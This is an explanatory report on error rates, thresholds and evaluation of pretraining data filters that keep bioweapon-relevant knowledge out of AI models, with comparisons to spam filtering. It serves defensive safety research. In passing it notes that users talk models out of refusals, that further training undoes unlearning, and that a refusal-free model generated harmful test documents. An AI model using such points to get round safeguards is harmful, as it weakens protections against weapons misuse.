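# False positives and false negatives in safety filters for AI pretraining data

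## What a pretraining data filter does, and the two ways it can be wrong

A pretraining data filter removes selected material from an AI model's training data before training starts. The data may be text or biological sequences such as proteins. Developers have screened web text for adult and toxic content for years. More recently, they have also used filters to remove technical knowledge, especially biology that could help someone make a weapon.

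Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. The developer runs a very large body of data, called the corpus, through the model and adjusts the model's weights so that it predicts the data better. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Some developers finish pretraining with annealing, a short stage on higher-quality and more specialised data. Pretraining produces a base model, which contains most of the finished product's knowledge. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves, and is usually when developers teach it to refuse dangerous requests.

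Refusal training does not remove a model's knowledge. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) finds that safeguards added after pretraining have a poor record. Users persuade models not to refuse, and a little further training undoes "unlearning" methods, which try to erase knowledge from a trained model. The paper concludes that a capability is extremely hard to remove once a base model has it. The problem is worse for open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter and which the developer cannot recall. *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, argues that keeping knowledge out of a model is a more durable safeguard than training the model to refuse. For example, a model that never learned how to make bombs is little help to someone trying to build one, even if it refuses nothing.

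One drawback of filtering early is that a developer may discover only at the end of a long training run that the filter worked badly, and may then have to retrain the model from scratch (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*). It therefore matters a good deal how often filters are wrong, and whether they remove too much or too little.

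### One document's way through the filter

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the blog post, describes its filter in enough detail to follow a single document through it. An invented example is a county health department's web page about a measles outbreak, with a paragraph on how the laboratory confirmed the cases.

The first stage is a blocklist of 6,178 scientific terms, which a language model extracted from papers on the target subject. Looking up strings takes very little compute, which matters because the main corpus has about 410 million documents. Any document with fewer than two of the terms goes straight into the training data, as about 92% of the corpus does. The measles page contains two, so it is flagged.

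The measles page therefore goes on to a classifier, a small language model that the researchers had trained on about 198,000 labelled examples. The classifier gives the page a score between 0 and 1, and the filter removes the page if its score is above a set threshold. The classifier scores long documents in chunks, and one chunk above the threshold is enough for the filter to remove the whole document. O'Brien and colleagues trained some models on data filtered with a threshold of 0.0105 and others with a threshold of 0.5. If the measles page scored 0.03, the first setting would remove it and the second would keep it. Their strictest version left out the classifier and removed every document with two blocklist terms, including this page. On the annealing data, the three versions removed 9.4% of documents (no classifier), 5.0% (threshold 0.0105) and 2.0% (threshold 0.5).

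Other filters skip the low-compute first pass. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), from the AI developer Anthropic, describes one that scores every document with a small classifier and removes those that score above a threshold.

Filtering leaves less text to train on, which may make a model worse for reasons unrelated to the filter's target. Chen and colleagues started from a larger pool, so that the filtered and unfiltered sets had the same number of documents. O'Brien and colleagues refilled their annealing data with documents that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had cleared, which kept the share of scientific text roughly constant. This probably makes the filter look a little better than it is, since it replaces the removed biology text with other biology text.

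### Counting the errors

A false positive is a harmless item that the filter removes. The measles page would be one if the filter removed it. A false negative is a hazardous item that the filter leaves in the corpus. Hazardous material left in this way is called leakage.

To illustrate the standard measures, suppose a corpus has 1,000 documents, of which 20 are truly hazardous. The base rate, the hazardous share of the corpus, is 2% regardless of how the filter is set.

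| | Threshold 0.9 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous, removed | 10 | 16 | 19 |
| Hazardous, left in (false negatives) | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| Harmless, removed (false positives) | 2 | 8 | 76 |
| Harmless, left in | 978 | 972 | 904 |
| Precision: share of removed items that were hazardous | 83% | 67% | 20% |
| Recall: share of hazardous items removed | 50% | 80% | 95% |
| False positive rate: share of harmless items removed | 0.2% | 0.8% | 7.8% |
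| F1 score | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.33 |

Lowering the threshold removes more of the hazardous documents but also more of the harmless ones, so recall and the false positive rate both rise and precision falls. At the lowest setting, the false positive rate is only 7.8%, but that amounts to 76 of the 980 harmless documents. The filter also removes nearly all of the hazardous documents, but there are so few that they make up only 19 of the 95 removed.

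The F1 score combines precision (P) and recall (R) into one figure, their harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R). Here it is highest at the middle setting. Rathi and Radford chose the threshold that gave the highest F1 on documents they had held back for the purpose. O'Brien and colleagues chose to over-filter to keep false negatives down. F1 weights precision and recall equally, which is more a convenience than a judgement about harm. A developer who thinks one missed document is far worse than one wrongly removed paper would want a lower threshold than the one that maximises F1.

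### Hazardous according to whom

To fill in the table, somebody has to know which 20 documents are hazardous, and biology has no agreed list. Much of the relevant science is dual-use knowledge, meaning that it can be used for both legitimate work and serious harm. Chen and colleagues say it is an open question to what extent a filter can pick out the harmful part.

There is little to dispute about filtering the most dangerous material. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assumes that no developer gains from having bioweapon protocols in the corpus, and proposes that developers share filters for them. Less extreme material is harder to classify. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) sort biology into three levels: general biology, which a model should keep; expert topics close to weapons work, which they would remove; and weapons instructions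 themselves. The expert topics include research on viral vectors, modified viruses that carry genes into cells. They acknowledge that this research has large benefits for gene therapy, but would still remove it because they think wide public access to the details would bring little value and could do harm. By that standard, deleting a gene-therapy paper is a correct removal. A hospital laboratory would call the same deletion a false positive, even if it understood the paper in the same way.

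*Position* (2026), a paper arguing that AI alignment techniques can also serve as tools for censorship, points out that filtering removes whatever someone has "deemed unwanted". O'Brien and colleagues say that drawing the boundary around what to filter usually leaves grey areas, and that they used an existing benchmark as their target instead of drawing one themselves. Precision and recall in their tests therefore measure agreement with that benchmark's definition of hazard.

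People who apply such labels do not always agree. For *ConceptGuard* (2026), a benchmark for unlearning, two graduate students independently checked about 1,000 concepts that a language model had tagged as dual-use. They marked each one as dual-use, as inherently harmful or too narrow, or as unclear. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.81, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. That is good, but too low to treat every mismatch between a classifier and a label as the classifier's mistake. Both students were in computing, one of them in cybersecurity, so the figure is only a loose guide to how well two virologists would agree when labeling papers in their own field.

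### Proxy knowledge, and two multiple-choice tests

Researchers also need to check whether a filtered model lacks hazardous knowledge. A public test of the most dangerous material would itself help attackers, so researchers test proxy knowledge, which is less sensitive knowledge that Li and colleagues call a "precursor, neighbor, or component" of the hazardous kind.

The usual test is WMDP-Bio, the biology part of Li and colleagues' benchmark. It has 1,273 questions with four options each, so guessing gives 25%. Specialists wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. A model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with misuse. A high score is weaker evidence that a model could help, because it may know the facts but be unable to reason from them to a working sequence of steps.

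Li and colleagues tested the proxy with 122 biology questions they had withheld as too sensitive to publish. They gave these questions to two models before and after an unlearning procedure, and both times the models scored about the same on the withheld questions as on the public ones. This is decent support for the proxy, but it comes from two models and from unlearning rather than filtering.

Models can also get some of the test's questions right without the knowledge it is meant to measure, which matters for filters. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, and that three language models picked the right option on 405 questions from the answer options alone. They dropped those questions and kept the other 868 as a more robust version. They also made a version that hides the options and checks which of the four answers the model rates as most probable.

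Filtering studies use MMLU to detect collateral damage, the loss of knowledge the filter was not meant to remove. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced the benchmark, which has 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects, from law and history to mathematics and ordinary biology. If WMDP-Bio scores fall and MMLU scores hold, the filter seems to have removed the knowledge it targeted and little else.

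However, these two tests can miss damage to legitimate virology knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues measured harmless biology knowledge with only MMLU's high-school and college questions. They left out virology and medical genetics because those overlap too much with WMDP-Bio. This makes for a clean contrast, but legitimate virology is the knowledge most exposed to false positives, and a model that lost it would show no damage on that biology score. If the loss appeared at all, it would be as a lower WMDP-Bio score, which counts as success.

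The same caution about proxies applies outside text. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), a study of models that learn from protein sequences, describes its metrics as proxies that can show that filtering removed a capability, but not how dangerous any of the models is in absolute terms.

### Wrong about the document, wrong about the model

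Precision and recall measure a filter's decisions about documents. Developers care more about the trained model, and these measures predict its behavior less well than one might expect.

Some leakage can be harmless. O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist missed about 2% of the target documents in a test on labelled papers. A model they trained on the data that passed the blocklist still scored no better than chance on the version of WMDP-Bio without visible options, though it scored about ten points above chance on the multiple-choice version.

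Conversely, a model can learn from material that a count of documents would miss. Rathi and Radford give the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model that could produce basic French after training on English pages, some of which contained stray French phrases. A model could likewise learn from a hazardous paragraph in a page that the filter correctly labels harmless and keeps. This is part of the case for token-level filtering, which removes only the offending words and word pieces and keeps the rest of the document. Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether dangerous capabilities might emerge even from entirely benign data. If they can, even a filter with 100% recall would not guarantee a model without those capabilities.

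A classifier with a higher F1 score does not always filter better. The classifier with the highest F1 score in Chen and colleagues' tests, 0.96, was a large model working from written instructions. It took too much compute to run on the whole corpus, so they added it as a second step after a smaller classifier that had scored 0.94. The model trained on the resulting data scored slightly higher on hazardous questions than a model trained on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues suspect the problem was their test documents, which a language model had written and which may not have resembled real web pages. The F1 scores could be accurate for those documents without predicting how well the classifiers work on the corpus.

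The evidence on lost knowledge looks more reassuring at first. O'Brien and colleagues think their filters "likely have high false-positive rates", though they never measured the rate on the real corpus. Their strictest filter removed between 8% and 10% of the documents, and general test scores barely changed. EleutherAI came to think that underfiltering is a more common concern than overfiltering. That may be right for broad abilities, which a model can learn from almost any large sample of text. It is less convincing for specialised abilities, and O'Brien and colleagues warn of effects that standard benchmarks would not detect.

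They suspect that filtering works because precise scientific knowledge, unlike a general tendency such as rudeness, comes from only a small subset of the training documents, so removing those documents removes the knowledge. If so, the same must be true of harmless science. A filter with a very low false positive rate could still delete most of the few dozen papers on some minor livestock virus. A model trained on the remaining data would then know almost nothing about that virus, but its MMLU score would be unchanged.

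## How error costs and base rates set a threshold: theory and the example of spam filters

A developer with a working classifier still has to choose the score above which the filter removes a document. Decision theory has a standard rule for this, but the developer must say how much worse one kind of error is than the other, and the classifier's scores must work as probabilities. Designers of spam filters have applied the rule since the 1990s, although they, unlike developers of safety filters, treat a false positive as worse than a false negative. Their tests show what tends to go wrong with the rule.

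### The cost rule

Suppose that leaving a hazardous document in the corpus is k times as bad as removing a harmless one, and that correct decisions cost nothing. Let one wrongful removal cost 1 unit, so that one miss costs k units. Now take a document whose probability of being hazardous is p. If the developer keeps it, the expected cost is pk, because the cost of k arises only if the document is hazardous. If the developer removes it, the expected cost is 1 − p, because the cost of 1 arises only if it is harmless. Removal is the cheaper choice when

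1 − p < pk, which rearranges to p > 1/(1 + k).

If the two errors are equally bad, k is 1 and the threshold is 0.5. The threshold falls to 0.01 if a miss is 99 times as bad as a wrongful removal, and rises to 0.99 if the reverse is true. Only the ratio matters, so a developer does not need to estimate how bad either error is in absolute terms.

Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001) sets out the general form of this rule. Under this rule, it can be right to act as if something is true when it is probably false. Elkan's example is a bank that refuses a large card payment that is most likely legitimate. Similarly, a filter with k at 99 should remove a document that is 98% likely to be harmless.

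The assumption that correct decisions cost nothing is doubtful for dual-use documents. Elkan criticises the costs supplied with a set of German loan applications, which charge a bank 1 for refusing a good customer and 0 for refusing a bad one. The bank's cash flow is the same after either refusal, so the two costs should be equal. A developer could make a similar mistake by assuming that correct removals cost nothing. If a gene-therapy paper would have taught the model something useful, removing it loses that benefit even when the removal is correct. If removal costs 1 unit either way, the threshold becomes 1/k. The change is tiny when k is 99, but when k is 2 the threshold rises from a third to a half, and when k is 1 or less the filter should not remove anything.

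### When hazardous documents are rare

The rule applies to one document at a time, but the number of errors across a corpus also depends on the base rate. Consider a corpus of 410 million documents, about the size of the main one that O'Brien and colleagues filtered. Suppose, as a hypothetical, that 0.1% of the documents are hazardous and that the filter has a recall of 98% and a false positive rate of 1%.

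The corpus contains 410,000 hazardous documents. The filter removes 401,800 of them and leaves 8,200. It also removes 1% of the 409.6 million harmless documents, or about 4.1 million. The filter therefore removes roughly ten harmless documents for every hazardous one, a precision of about 9%. The table shows the same filter on corpora of the same size with other base rates.

| Base rate | Hazardous, removed | Hazardous, left in | Harmless, removed | Precision |
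|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34% | 137 million | 2.8 million | 2.7 million | 98% |
| 1% | 4.0 million | 82,000 | 4.1 million | 50% |
| 0.1% | 402,000 | 8,200 | 4.1 million | 9% |
| 0.01% | 40,200 | 820 | 4.1 million | 1% |

Collections of labelled examples often contain a large share of hazardous documents, because a classifier needs plenty of both hazardous and harmless examples. In the collection that O'Brien and colleagues used to train their classifier, 34% of the examples were in the target class, a larger share than in any real corpus. A filter with 98% precision on such a collection could have 9% precision on the corpus with the same recall and false positive rate. Those two rates carry over better because each is measured on only one kind of document, but they still require the labelled documents to resemble the ones in the corpus.

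This filter has a precision of 9% and removes 1% of the harmless text. Whether it is worth running depends on k, the number of wrongful removals that are as bad as one miss. With no filter, all 410,000 hazardous documents stay, which is as bad as 410,000k wrongful removals. With the filter, there are 8,200 misses and 4.1 million wrongful removals, for a total of 8,200k plus 4.1 million. The two totals are equal when k is about 10. A developer who thinks a miss is 50 times as bad as a wrongful removal should accept the low precision, while one who thinks it is 5 times as bad would do better without this filter.

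The developer could also look for a better filter. To reach 50% precision at the same recall and a base rate of 0.1%, the false positive rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.1%. The filter would have to wrongly flag only about a tenth as many harmless documents, even though some of them look very much like hazardous ones.

### Two stages in sequence

One way to restore harmless documents is to send everything the filter flags to a more careful classifier, and to remove only what both stages flag. The overall rates are then products:

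recall = R₁ × R₂
false positive rate = F₁ × F₂

R₁ and F₁ are the recall and false positive rate of the first stage. R₂ and F₂ are those of the second stage, measured only on documents that the first stage flagged. R₂ cannot be more than 1, so the second stage can lower overall recall but never raise it. A hazardous document that the first stage misses goes into the corpus, however good the second classifier is.

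Suppose the filter in the example gets a second stage that confirms 95% of the hazardous documents the first stage flagged and 10% of the harmless ones. Wrongful removals drop from 4.1 million to about 410,000, and precision rises from 9% to 48%. Recall falls from 98% to 93.1%, so the number of hazardous documents left in the data rises from 8,200 to about 28,300. The second stage therefore restores about 3.7 million harmless documents but adds about 20,000 misses. By the cost rule, it is worthwhile unless a miss is more than about 180 times as bad as a wrongful removal.

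O'Brien and colleagues describe their classifier stage as a review that gives fewer false positives and more false negatives. The blocklist alone removed 8.42% of documents in the main corpus. With the classifier added after it at a threshold of 0.5, the filter removed 0.94%. The classifier therefore returned about 31 million documents to the corpus, though the removal figures don't measure how many of those were hazardous.

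A second-stage classifier will clear a smaller share of the harmless documents it receives than tests on ordinary web pages suggest. Most ordinary pages have nothing to do with biology, but the harmless documents that reach the second stage resembled harmful ones closely enough to be flagged, like the measles page with its laboratory terms.

A developer can also run two classifiers and remove every document that either one flags. Adding the second classifier can raise both recall and the false positive rate, but can't lower either. Chen and colleagues added a list of hazardous names to their main classifier and found no consistent improvement in the trade-off between safety and usefulness. They suspect that the classifier was already catching most of the documents that contained those names.

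### Spam filters, where the costs run the other way

Most people would rather see some junk than lose a real message, so for a spam filter k is well below 1. *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail* (Sahami, Dumais and colleagues, 1998) described a filter that learned from a user's own mail and treated a message as junk only if the probability that it was junk exceeded 99.9%. By the cost rule, this threshold is right if losing a real message is 999 times as bad as seeing a piece of junk.

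Sahami and colleagues trained one version of their filter on a year of a user's mail and ran it on the 222 messages that arrived the following week. It caught 36 of the 45 junk messages and misfiled 3 of the 177 legitimate ones. One of the three was junk that someone had forwarded with a comment, and the other two were news stories that did not matter much to the user. The researchers concluded that such a filter was ready for practical use. Three misfiled messages are too few to show how often it would lose something important.

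The same test shows how far a score can be from a probability. Of the 39 messages the filter removed, 3 were mistakes, nearly 8%. If every removed message had really been at least 99.9% likely to be junk, at most about one removal in a thousand would have been a mistake. Sahami and colleagues did not expect accurate probabilities, because their classifier treated words as independent evidence, which they are not. After looking at the scores it produced, they judged that 99.9% was still a reasonable threshold.

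A ratio of 999 to 1 makes sense if the filter deletes what it blocks. In *An Evaluation of Naive Bayesian Anti-Spam Filtering* (2000), Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues argued that the ratio should be lower if the user or the sender can recover a blocked message. Their ratio, λ, is the cost of losing a real message divided by the cost of letting a spam message through. It equals 1/k in the notation used here and gives a threshold of λ/(1 + λ). In a companion paper from the same year, *Learning to Filter Spam E-Mail*, Androutsopoulos, Paliouras and colleagues assigned the lowest ratio to a filter that only marks messages.

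| What the filter does with a suspected message | λ | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes it | 999 | 0.999 |
| Returns it, asking the sender to use a private address | 9 | 0.9 |
| Flags it and leaves it in the inbox | 1 | 0.5 |

Androutsopoulos and colleagues tested a filter at all three ratios on 2,412 messages from a linguistics mailing list, mixed with 481 pieces of spam. They compared its total cost with that of having no filter. The best versions cut the cost to roughly a fifth at a ratio of 1 and a quarter at a ratio of 9. At 999, the filter beat having no filter with only one of the vocabulary sizes they tried, and only when trained on all the data. At that ratio, losing a single legitimate message costs 999 units, while letting all the spam through costs 481. They concluded that the filter was not viable if it deleted mail, but useful with a safety net, even though precision was above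 99% in both cases.

Both papers also reject the F-measure, the family of scores to which F1 belongs, because its weighting cannot be tied to the cost ratio.

By 2005 spam researchers had stopped trying to settle on one ratio for everyone. That year the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of shared tests for search and filtering software, compared 53 spam filters. In *TREC 2005 Spam Track Overview*, Cormack and Lynam reported the share of real mail each filter lost and the share of spam it missed separately. They compared these rates to a car's deaths per 100 million kilometres and its fuel use per 100 kilometres. A designer wants both to be low, but adding them makes no sense. They also left out accuracy, the share of all messages classified correctly, because tuning a filter for accuracy leads to an unsuitable threshold.

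*The TREC 2005 Spam Filter Evaluation Track* (Cormack, 2006) reports that ranking the filters by lost mail gives nearly the opposite order from ranking them by missed spam, so one number was not enough to compare them. Bogofilter lost 0.01% of real mail and missed 10.47% of spam, while CRM-114 lost 2.56% and missed 0.15%. Much of the difference came from where each designer had set the threshold. To separate that effect from the quality of the classifier, the organisers also moved each filter's threshold across its whole range and recorded every pair of error rates it could reach. Readers can apply any cost ratio to these pairs. The best filter missed 9.89% of spam if it could lose only 0.01% of real mail, and 1.78% if it could lose 0.1%.

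### Spam folders, user corrections and uneven errors

Modern email services mostly avoid the deletion problem by moving suspected spam to a folder, so a user who checks the folder can reverse a false positive. Cormack and Lynam assume that users search the folder only occasionally, and perhaps never. They say the harm from a misfiled message depends on how likely the user is to notice it and how important it was, neither of which a filter's designer can easily measure.

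When users do move messages, their corrections become labels that a filter can learn from, but a message that nobody moved may still be in the wrong place. For one of the private test collections, Cormack and Lynam used 49,086 messages received by one person, who had reported mistakes to a spam filter over about eight months. The resulting labels still counted 421 spam messages as real mail. A filter that caught those messages would have appeared to make 421 false positives, enough to overstate the error rate of the best filters more than tenfold. The researchers corrected the labels by running several filters over the mail and having a person recheck every message on which a filter and the label disagreed.

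Some messages were hard to judge even when read carefully. In a collection of old company mail, the researchers first labelled many betting-pool announcements, stock tips and religious mailings as spam, then decided that the recipients had probably signed up for them. They kept such hard cases in the test. Cormack warns that dropping them biases the results and may make filters look better than they are.

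An overall error rate can also hide large differences between groups of senders. Before the 2020 US elections, Iqbal, Khan and colleagues signed up 102 new email accounts to the mailing lists of 236 candidates and collected about 318,000 messages (*A Peek into the Political Biases in Email Spam Filtering Algorithms*, 2022). In accounts they left alone, Gmail sent 67.6% of the mail from right-wing candidates to the spam folder, and 8.2% of the mail from left-wing ones. Outlook and Yahoo marked a larger share of left-wing mail as spam. The rates at Outlook were 95.8% for left-wing and 75.4% for right-wing mail, and the gap at Yahoo was 14.2 percentage points. When the researchers compared only messages with similar wording or similar formatting, Gmail's gap stayed above 40 points.

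These figures are not quite false positive rates, since many people regard campaign mail as spam even if they once signed up for it. The services also responded differently to correction. When the researchers moved every message out of the spam folder in some accounts, five times over several weeks, Gmail's figure for right-wing mail fell from 67.6% to 5.34%. Outlook's figures fell by only 5 points for left-wing mail and 8.3 for right-wing mail, and Yahoo's hardly changed. Just reading the messages had almost no effect at any of the three.

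User labels may also have caused part of the gap. AEI's *Spam Filtering, Government Jawboning, and Synergies Between Litigation and Regulation* recounts that the Republican National Committee sued Google over Gmail's filtering, and Google replied that many users had marked the committee's messages as spam. If so, the filter was following its users' preferences, and subscribers who wanted the mail lost it because others did not want it. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of the suit in January 2026, ruling that Google is not a "common carrier" like an airline, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google’s Win in RNC’s Spam Email Case Upheld by 9th Cir* (2026). Google later announced a programme, starting on 8 September 2026, that lets approved political committees bypass the usual filtering if their spam rate stays below 0.3%, as reported by Horne (2026) in *Gmail is making it harder to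 ignore political fundraising emails*. This in effect gives those committees a more lenient threshold than other senders.

A pretraining filter could be just as uneven between scientific fields, with an overall false positive rate too low to show it.

### Two published thresholds

The cost rule can also be used in reverse to find the cost ratio that a threshold t implies. If the scores are probabilities, that ratio is k = (1 − t)/t. O'Brien and colleagues' threshold of 0.0105 gives a k of about 94, so a missed document would be about 94 times as bad as a wrongful removal. Chen and colleagues report their main result at a threshold of 0.939, which gives a k of about 1/15, so a wrongful removal would be about 15 times as bad as a miss. Taken literally, these ratios mean that O'Brien and colleagues were far more worried about leakage and Chen and colleagues about lost science, although both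 teams were trying to keep knowledge about weapons out of a model.

Neither team chose its threshold by weighing costs in this way, so the figures of 94 and 15 are not the teams' own estimates of relative cost. O'Brien and colleagues chose 0.0105 because it removed about 5% of the annealing data, and deliberately did little further tuning. Chen and colleagues trained models on data filtered at several thresholds. At 0.939, the models did worse on hazardous questions without a significant drop on the harmless tests. The broad contrast between the teams may still be real, since O'Brien and colleagues say they preferred to over-filter, while Chen and colleagues looked for a setting with no visible damage.

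They would mean something only if the scores were calibrated, so that about 1% of the documents scored 0.01 were hazardous and about 94% of those scored 0.94. Neither team reported checking this, and there are good reasons to doubt it for the classifier with the 0.0105 threshold. It learned from a collection that was 34% hazardous, and a classifier trained on such a mixture will tend to give scores that suit the mixture. Elkan gives a formula for converting a probability from one base rate to another. It is simplest in terms of odds, p/(1 − p):

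new odds = old odds × (odds of the new base rate ÷ odds of the old base rate)

Suppose again that 0.1% of the corpus is hazardous. The classifier scores only documents that the blocklist has flagged, and about 1.2% of those would be hazardous if the blocklist caught 98% of the hazardous documents. A score of 0.0105 would then correspond to a probability of about 0.024%, and the implied k would be about 4,100 instead of 94. This correction is unreliable because it assumes that the scores were accurate for the training mixture, and that hazardous and harmless documents look the same in the corpus as they did in training. Much of the training collection consisted of scientific papers and rewritten versions of them, while web pages are more varied.

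The filter applies its threshold to each chunk but removes the whole document if any chunk scores above it, so a long harmless document is more likely to be removed than a short one. If 1% of harmless chunks scored above the threshold, independently of each other, a harmless document of ten chunks would have nearly a 10% chance of removal.

Thresholds from different classifiers cannot be compared. If every score from a classifier were squared, the documents would stay in the same order, and a threshold of 0.01 would remove exactly what 0.1 had removed before. The useful comparison is between the classifiers' error rates on the same labelled documents.

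An uncalibrated score can still make a good filter. Elkan notes that classifiers of the type Sahami and colleagues used give scores too close to 0 or 1 but usually rank examples correctly. Elkan advises keeping the ranking and finding the threshold by experiment, which is roughly what Chen and colleagues did. Somebody must still decide how much lost science is acceptable for a given reduction in leakage, and a published threshold does not record that decision.

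### Where the comparison with email fails

Email users see the spam that gets through, and if an expected message does not arrive, they can look for it or ask the sender. The TREC tests went further and gave each filter the correct answer after every message. A pretraining filter gets no such feedback. No one is waiting for the measles page to reach the corpus, and its author will probably never learn that a filter removed it, whereas people whose posts a social media platform takes down can often appeal. If a user later finds that the model knows little about measles testing, there is no easy way to tell whether the filter was the cause. A developer who keeps the removed documents can restore them, but that helps only a later model or requires more training.

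The other difference is that documents in a corpus overlap in what they teach, which undermines the cost rule's assumption that each error has a fixed cost and that the costs add up. That assumption is roughly true of email, where a lost message may be the only copy. But if fifty pages in a corpus explain how a laboratory confirms measles, losing one does almost no harm, while losing the last one left deprives the model of whatever only those pages taught. Elkan allows costs to differ between examples, as when a bank loses more by approving a large fraudulent payment than a small one, but in a corpus the cost of removing one document depends on what the filter does with the others.

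A fixed k will therefore overstate the harm of false positives in well-covered subjects and understate it in obscure ones. Similarly, halving the number of leaked hazardous documents may not halve what a model learns from them. The 8,200 left in the earlier example might all repeat the same few facts, or they might together cover most of what the filter was supposed to remove.

Chen and colleagues' method of setting the threshold avoids some of this, because a trained model's test scores reflect the overlap between documents. The method takes a lot of compute, since each threshold needs its own training run. It also measures only the losses that the tests cover.

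## Tests of filters on labelled documents

Researchers usually measure a filter's errors by running it on labelled documents and counting how often it disagrees with the labels. O'Brien and colleagues, Chen and colleagues, and Rathi and Radford published such tests for filters they later used on training data. The best scores were a recall of 98% and F1 scores of up to 0.96, but these depend heavily on which documents were in the test. No team tested its filter on a random sample of its corpus labelled by human experts.

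### A blocklist and an unscored classifier

O'Brien and colleagues started with two collections of papers that Li and colleagues had released alongside WMDP. One has 24,453 papers on the target topics, including those used to create the WMDP-Bio questions. The other has 66,360 general biology papers. Li and colleagues used keywords to exclude papers on the hazardous topics from this second collection, which makes the labels cleaner but probably also removes many of the harmless papers that are hardest for a filter to classify, such as routine clinical studies of a dangerous virus.

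The researchers built the blocklist with the language model Llama 3.3 70B, which processed 15,231 of the target papers and picked out scientific terms that rarely appear in general text. The model then checked that each term was relevant to biological risk on its own. The researchers kept a term only if target papers accounted for at least 40% of its occurrences in the labelled papers. A term could therefore be included even if it appeared more often in harmless papers than in hazardous ones.

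The labelled documents were almost all scientific papers, while most of the corpus is web pages. To narrow the gap, the researchers had a smaller model rewrite every target paper, and some of the general ones, as a lecture transcript, an exam and an article. They also had Llama 3.3 70B label about 75,000 web pages that the blocklist had flagged. They trained the second-stage classifier on 198,184 of these documents. The classifier is a version of ModernBERT-Large, a small language model for analysing text rather than writing it.

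O'Brien and colleagues say that ModernBERT did better than two older models in early experiments, but they give no precision, recall or F1 score for it. They published test scores only for the blocklist, so the error rates of the second stage are unknown.

### Why the 44% precision does not apply to the corpus

The researchers tested the blocklist on two sets of documents. The first contained papers and rewrites, and the second added some of the web pages Llama had labelled. The table shows the published recall and precision, and the numbers of flagged documents they imply.

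| | Papers and rewrites | With web pages added |
|---|---|---|
| Target documents | 9,782 | 10,809 |
| Target documents flagged | 9,588 | 10,615 |
| Harmless documents | 12,884 | 19,521 |
| Harmless documents flagged | about 6,860 | about 13,500 |
| Recall | 98.0% | 98.2% |
| Precision | 58.3% | 44.0% |
| False positive rate | 53% | 69% |

In the second set, the blocklist flagged 10,615 of the 10,809 target documents (98.2%). If those were 44.0% of everything it flagged, it flagged about 24,100 documents in total, including about 13,500 of the 19,521 harmless ones (69%).

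Adding the web pages brought in 6,637 harmless documents and raised the number of false positives by almost exactly the same amount, because the researchers had only labelled pages that the blocklist had already flagged. For the same reason, the blocklist flagged all 1,027 of the added target pages, which raised recall slightly. These pages are a sensible sample for training the second-stage classifier, which only receives flagged documents, but they can't be used to estimate how often the blocklist is wrong on web pages in general.

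The blocklist flagged 8.42% of documents in the real corpus. Even if all the flagged documents were harmless, the false positive rate would be about 8.4%, far below 69%.

The 44% precision does not carry over to the corpus either. Target documents make up 36% of the second test set, and most of the harmless documents in that set are about biology or were already flagged. If 44% of the 34.5 million documents flagged in the corpus were hazardous, the corpus would contain at least 15 million hazardous documents, or 3.7% of its total.

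Llama's labels suggest a much lower precision of 11%, because Llama put about 8,540 of the 75,000 flagged pages in the target class. If those pages are typical of everything the blocklist flagged, about 3.9 million of the flagged documents are hazardous and 30.6 million are not. About 1% of the corpus would then be hazardous, ten times the 0.1% assumed in the earlier worked example, and the false positive rate would be about 7.5%.

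This estimate is rough, since O'Brien and colleagues do not say that they picked the pages at random, and Llama may have mislabelled some. At a threshold of 0.5, the second-stage classifier also confirmed about 11% of the documents that the blocklist flagged in the corpus, but this supports the estimate only weakly because the classifier was trained on Llama's labels.

The blocklist's 53% false positive rate on the first test set is more informative, at least for biology, because most of the harmless documents in that set are biology papers or rewrites of them. The strictest version of the filter, which has no second stage after the blocklist, may well delete around half of ordinary biology papers. This doesn't show up in an average over hundreds of millions of web pages, because most of them have nothing to do with biology.

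### Recall on web pages is unknown

O'Brien and colleagues conclude from the blocklist's recall that the filter probably catches the vast majority of target documents. This seems right for scientific papers, but they are about the easiest target documents for a blocklist to find, because they are full of technical terms and the terms on the list came from papers in the same collection.

There is no comparable evidence for web pages. The paper reports no labels for any of the roughly 375 million documents that the blocklist passed, and even a small share of hazardous pages among them would greatly reduce recall. If one in 1,000 were hazardous, the blocklist would have missed 375,000 documents, compared with the estimated 3.9 million it caught, for a recall of 91%. If one in 100 were hazardous, recall would be only 51%. The models trained on the filtered data knew little about the target subject,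 but that does not measure recall.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study of how text about AI affects the models that learn from it, used a keyword filter that favoured recall over precision. It flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data. The researchers thought that a filter like this was probably unsuitable for production training runs, and that more precise methods existed.

### Test documents written by a language model

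Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents, so they generated some with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model produced the harmless documents by answering chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, and a version without the usual refusals produced the harmful ones by answering WMDP questions. The researchers then compared several kinds of classifier.

| Classifier | How it decides | F1 score |
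|---|---|---|
| Large prompted model | Claude 3.5 Sonnet follows written rules about harmful content | 0.96 |
| Small fine-tuned model | Has learned from labelled examples | 0.94 |
| Loss comparison | Checks whether a model specialised in harmful text predicts the document much better than an ordinary model does | Below 0.94 |
| FastText | Has learned which words and word pairs suggest harm | Below 0.94 |
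| Name matching | Measures how densely a document mentions listed names | Not scored |

The researchers did not score name matching because they designed it to catch only some kinds of harm. They used the small fine-tuned model for the full corpus.

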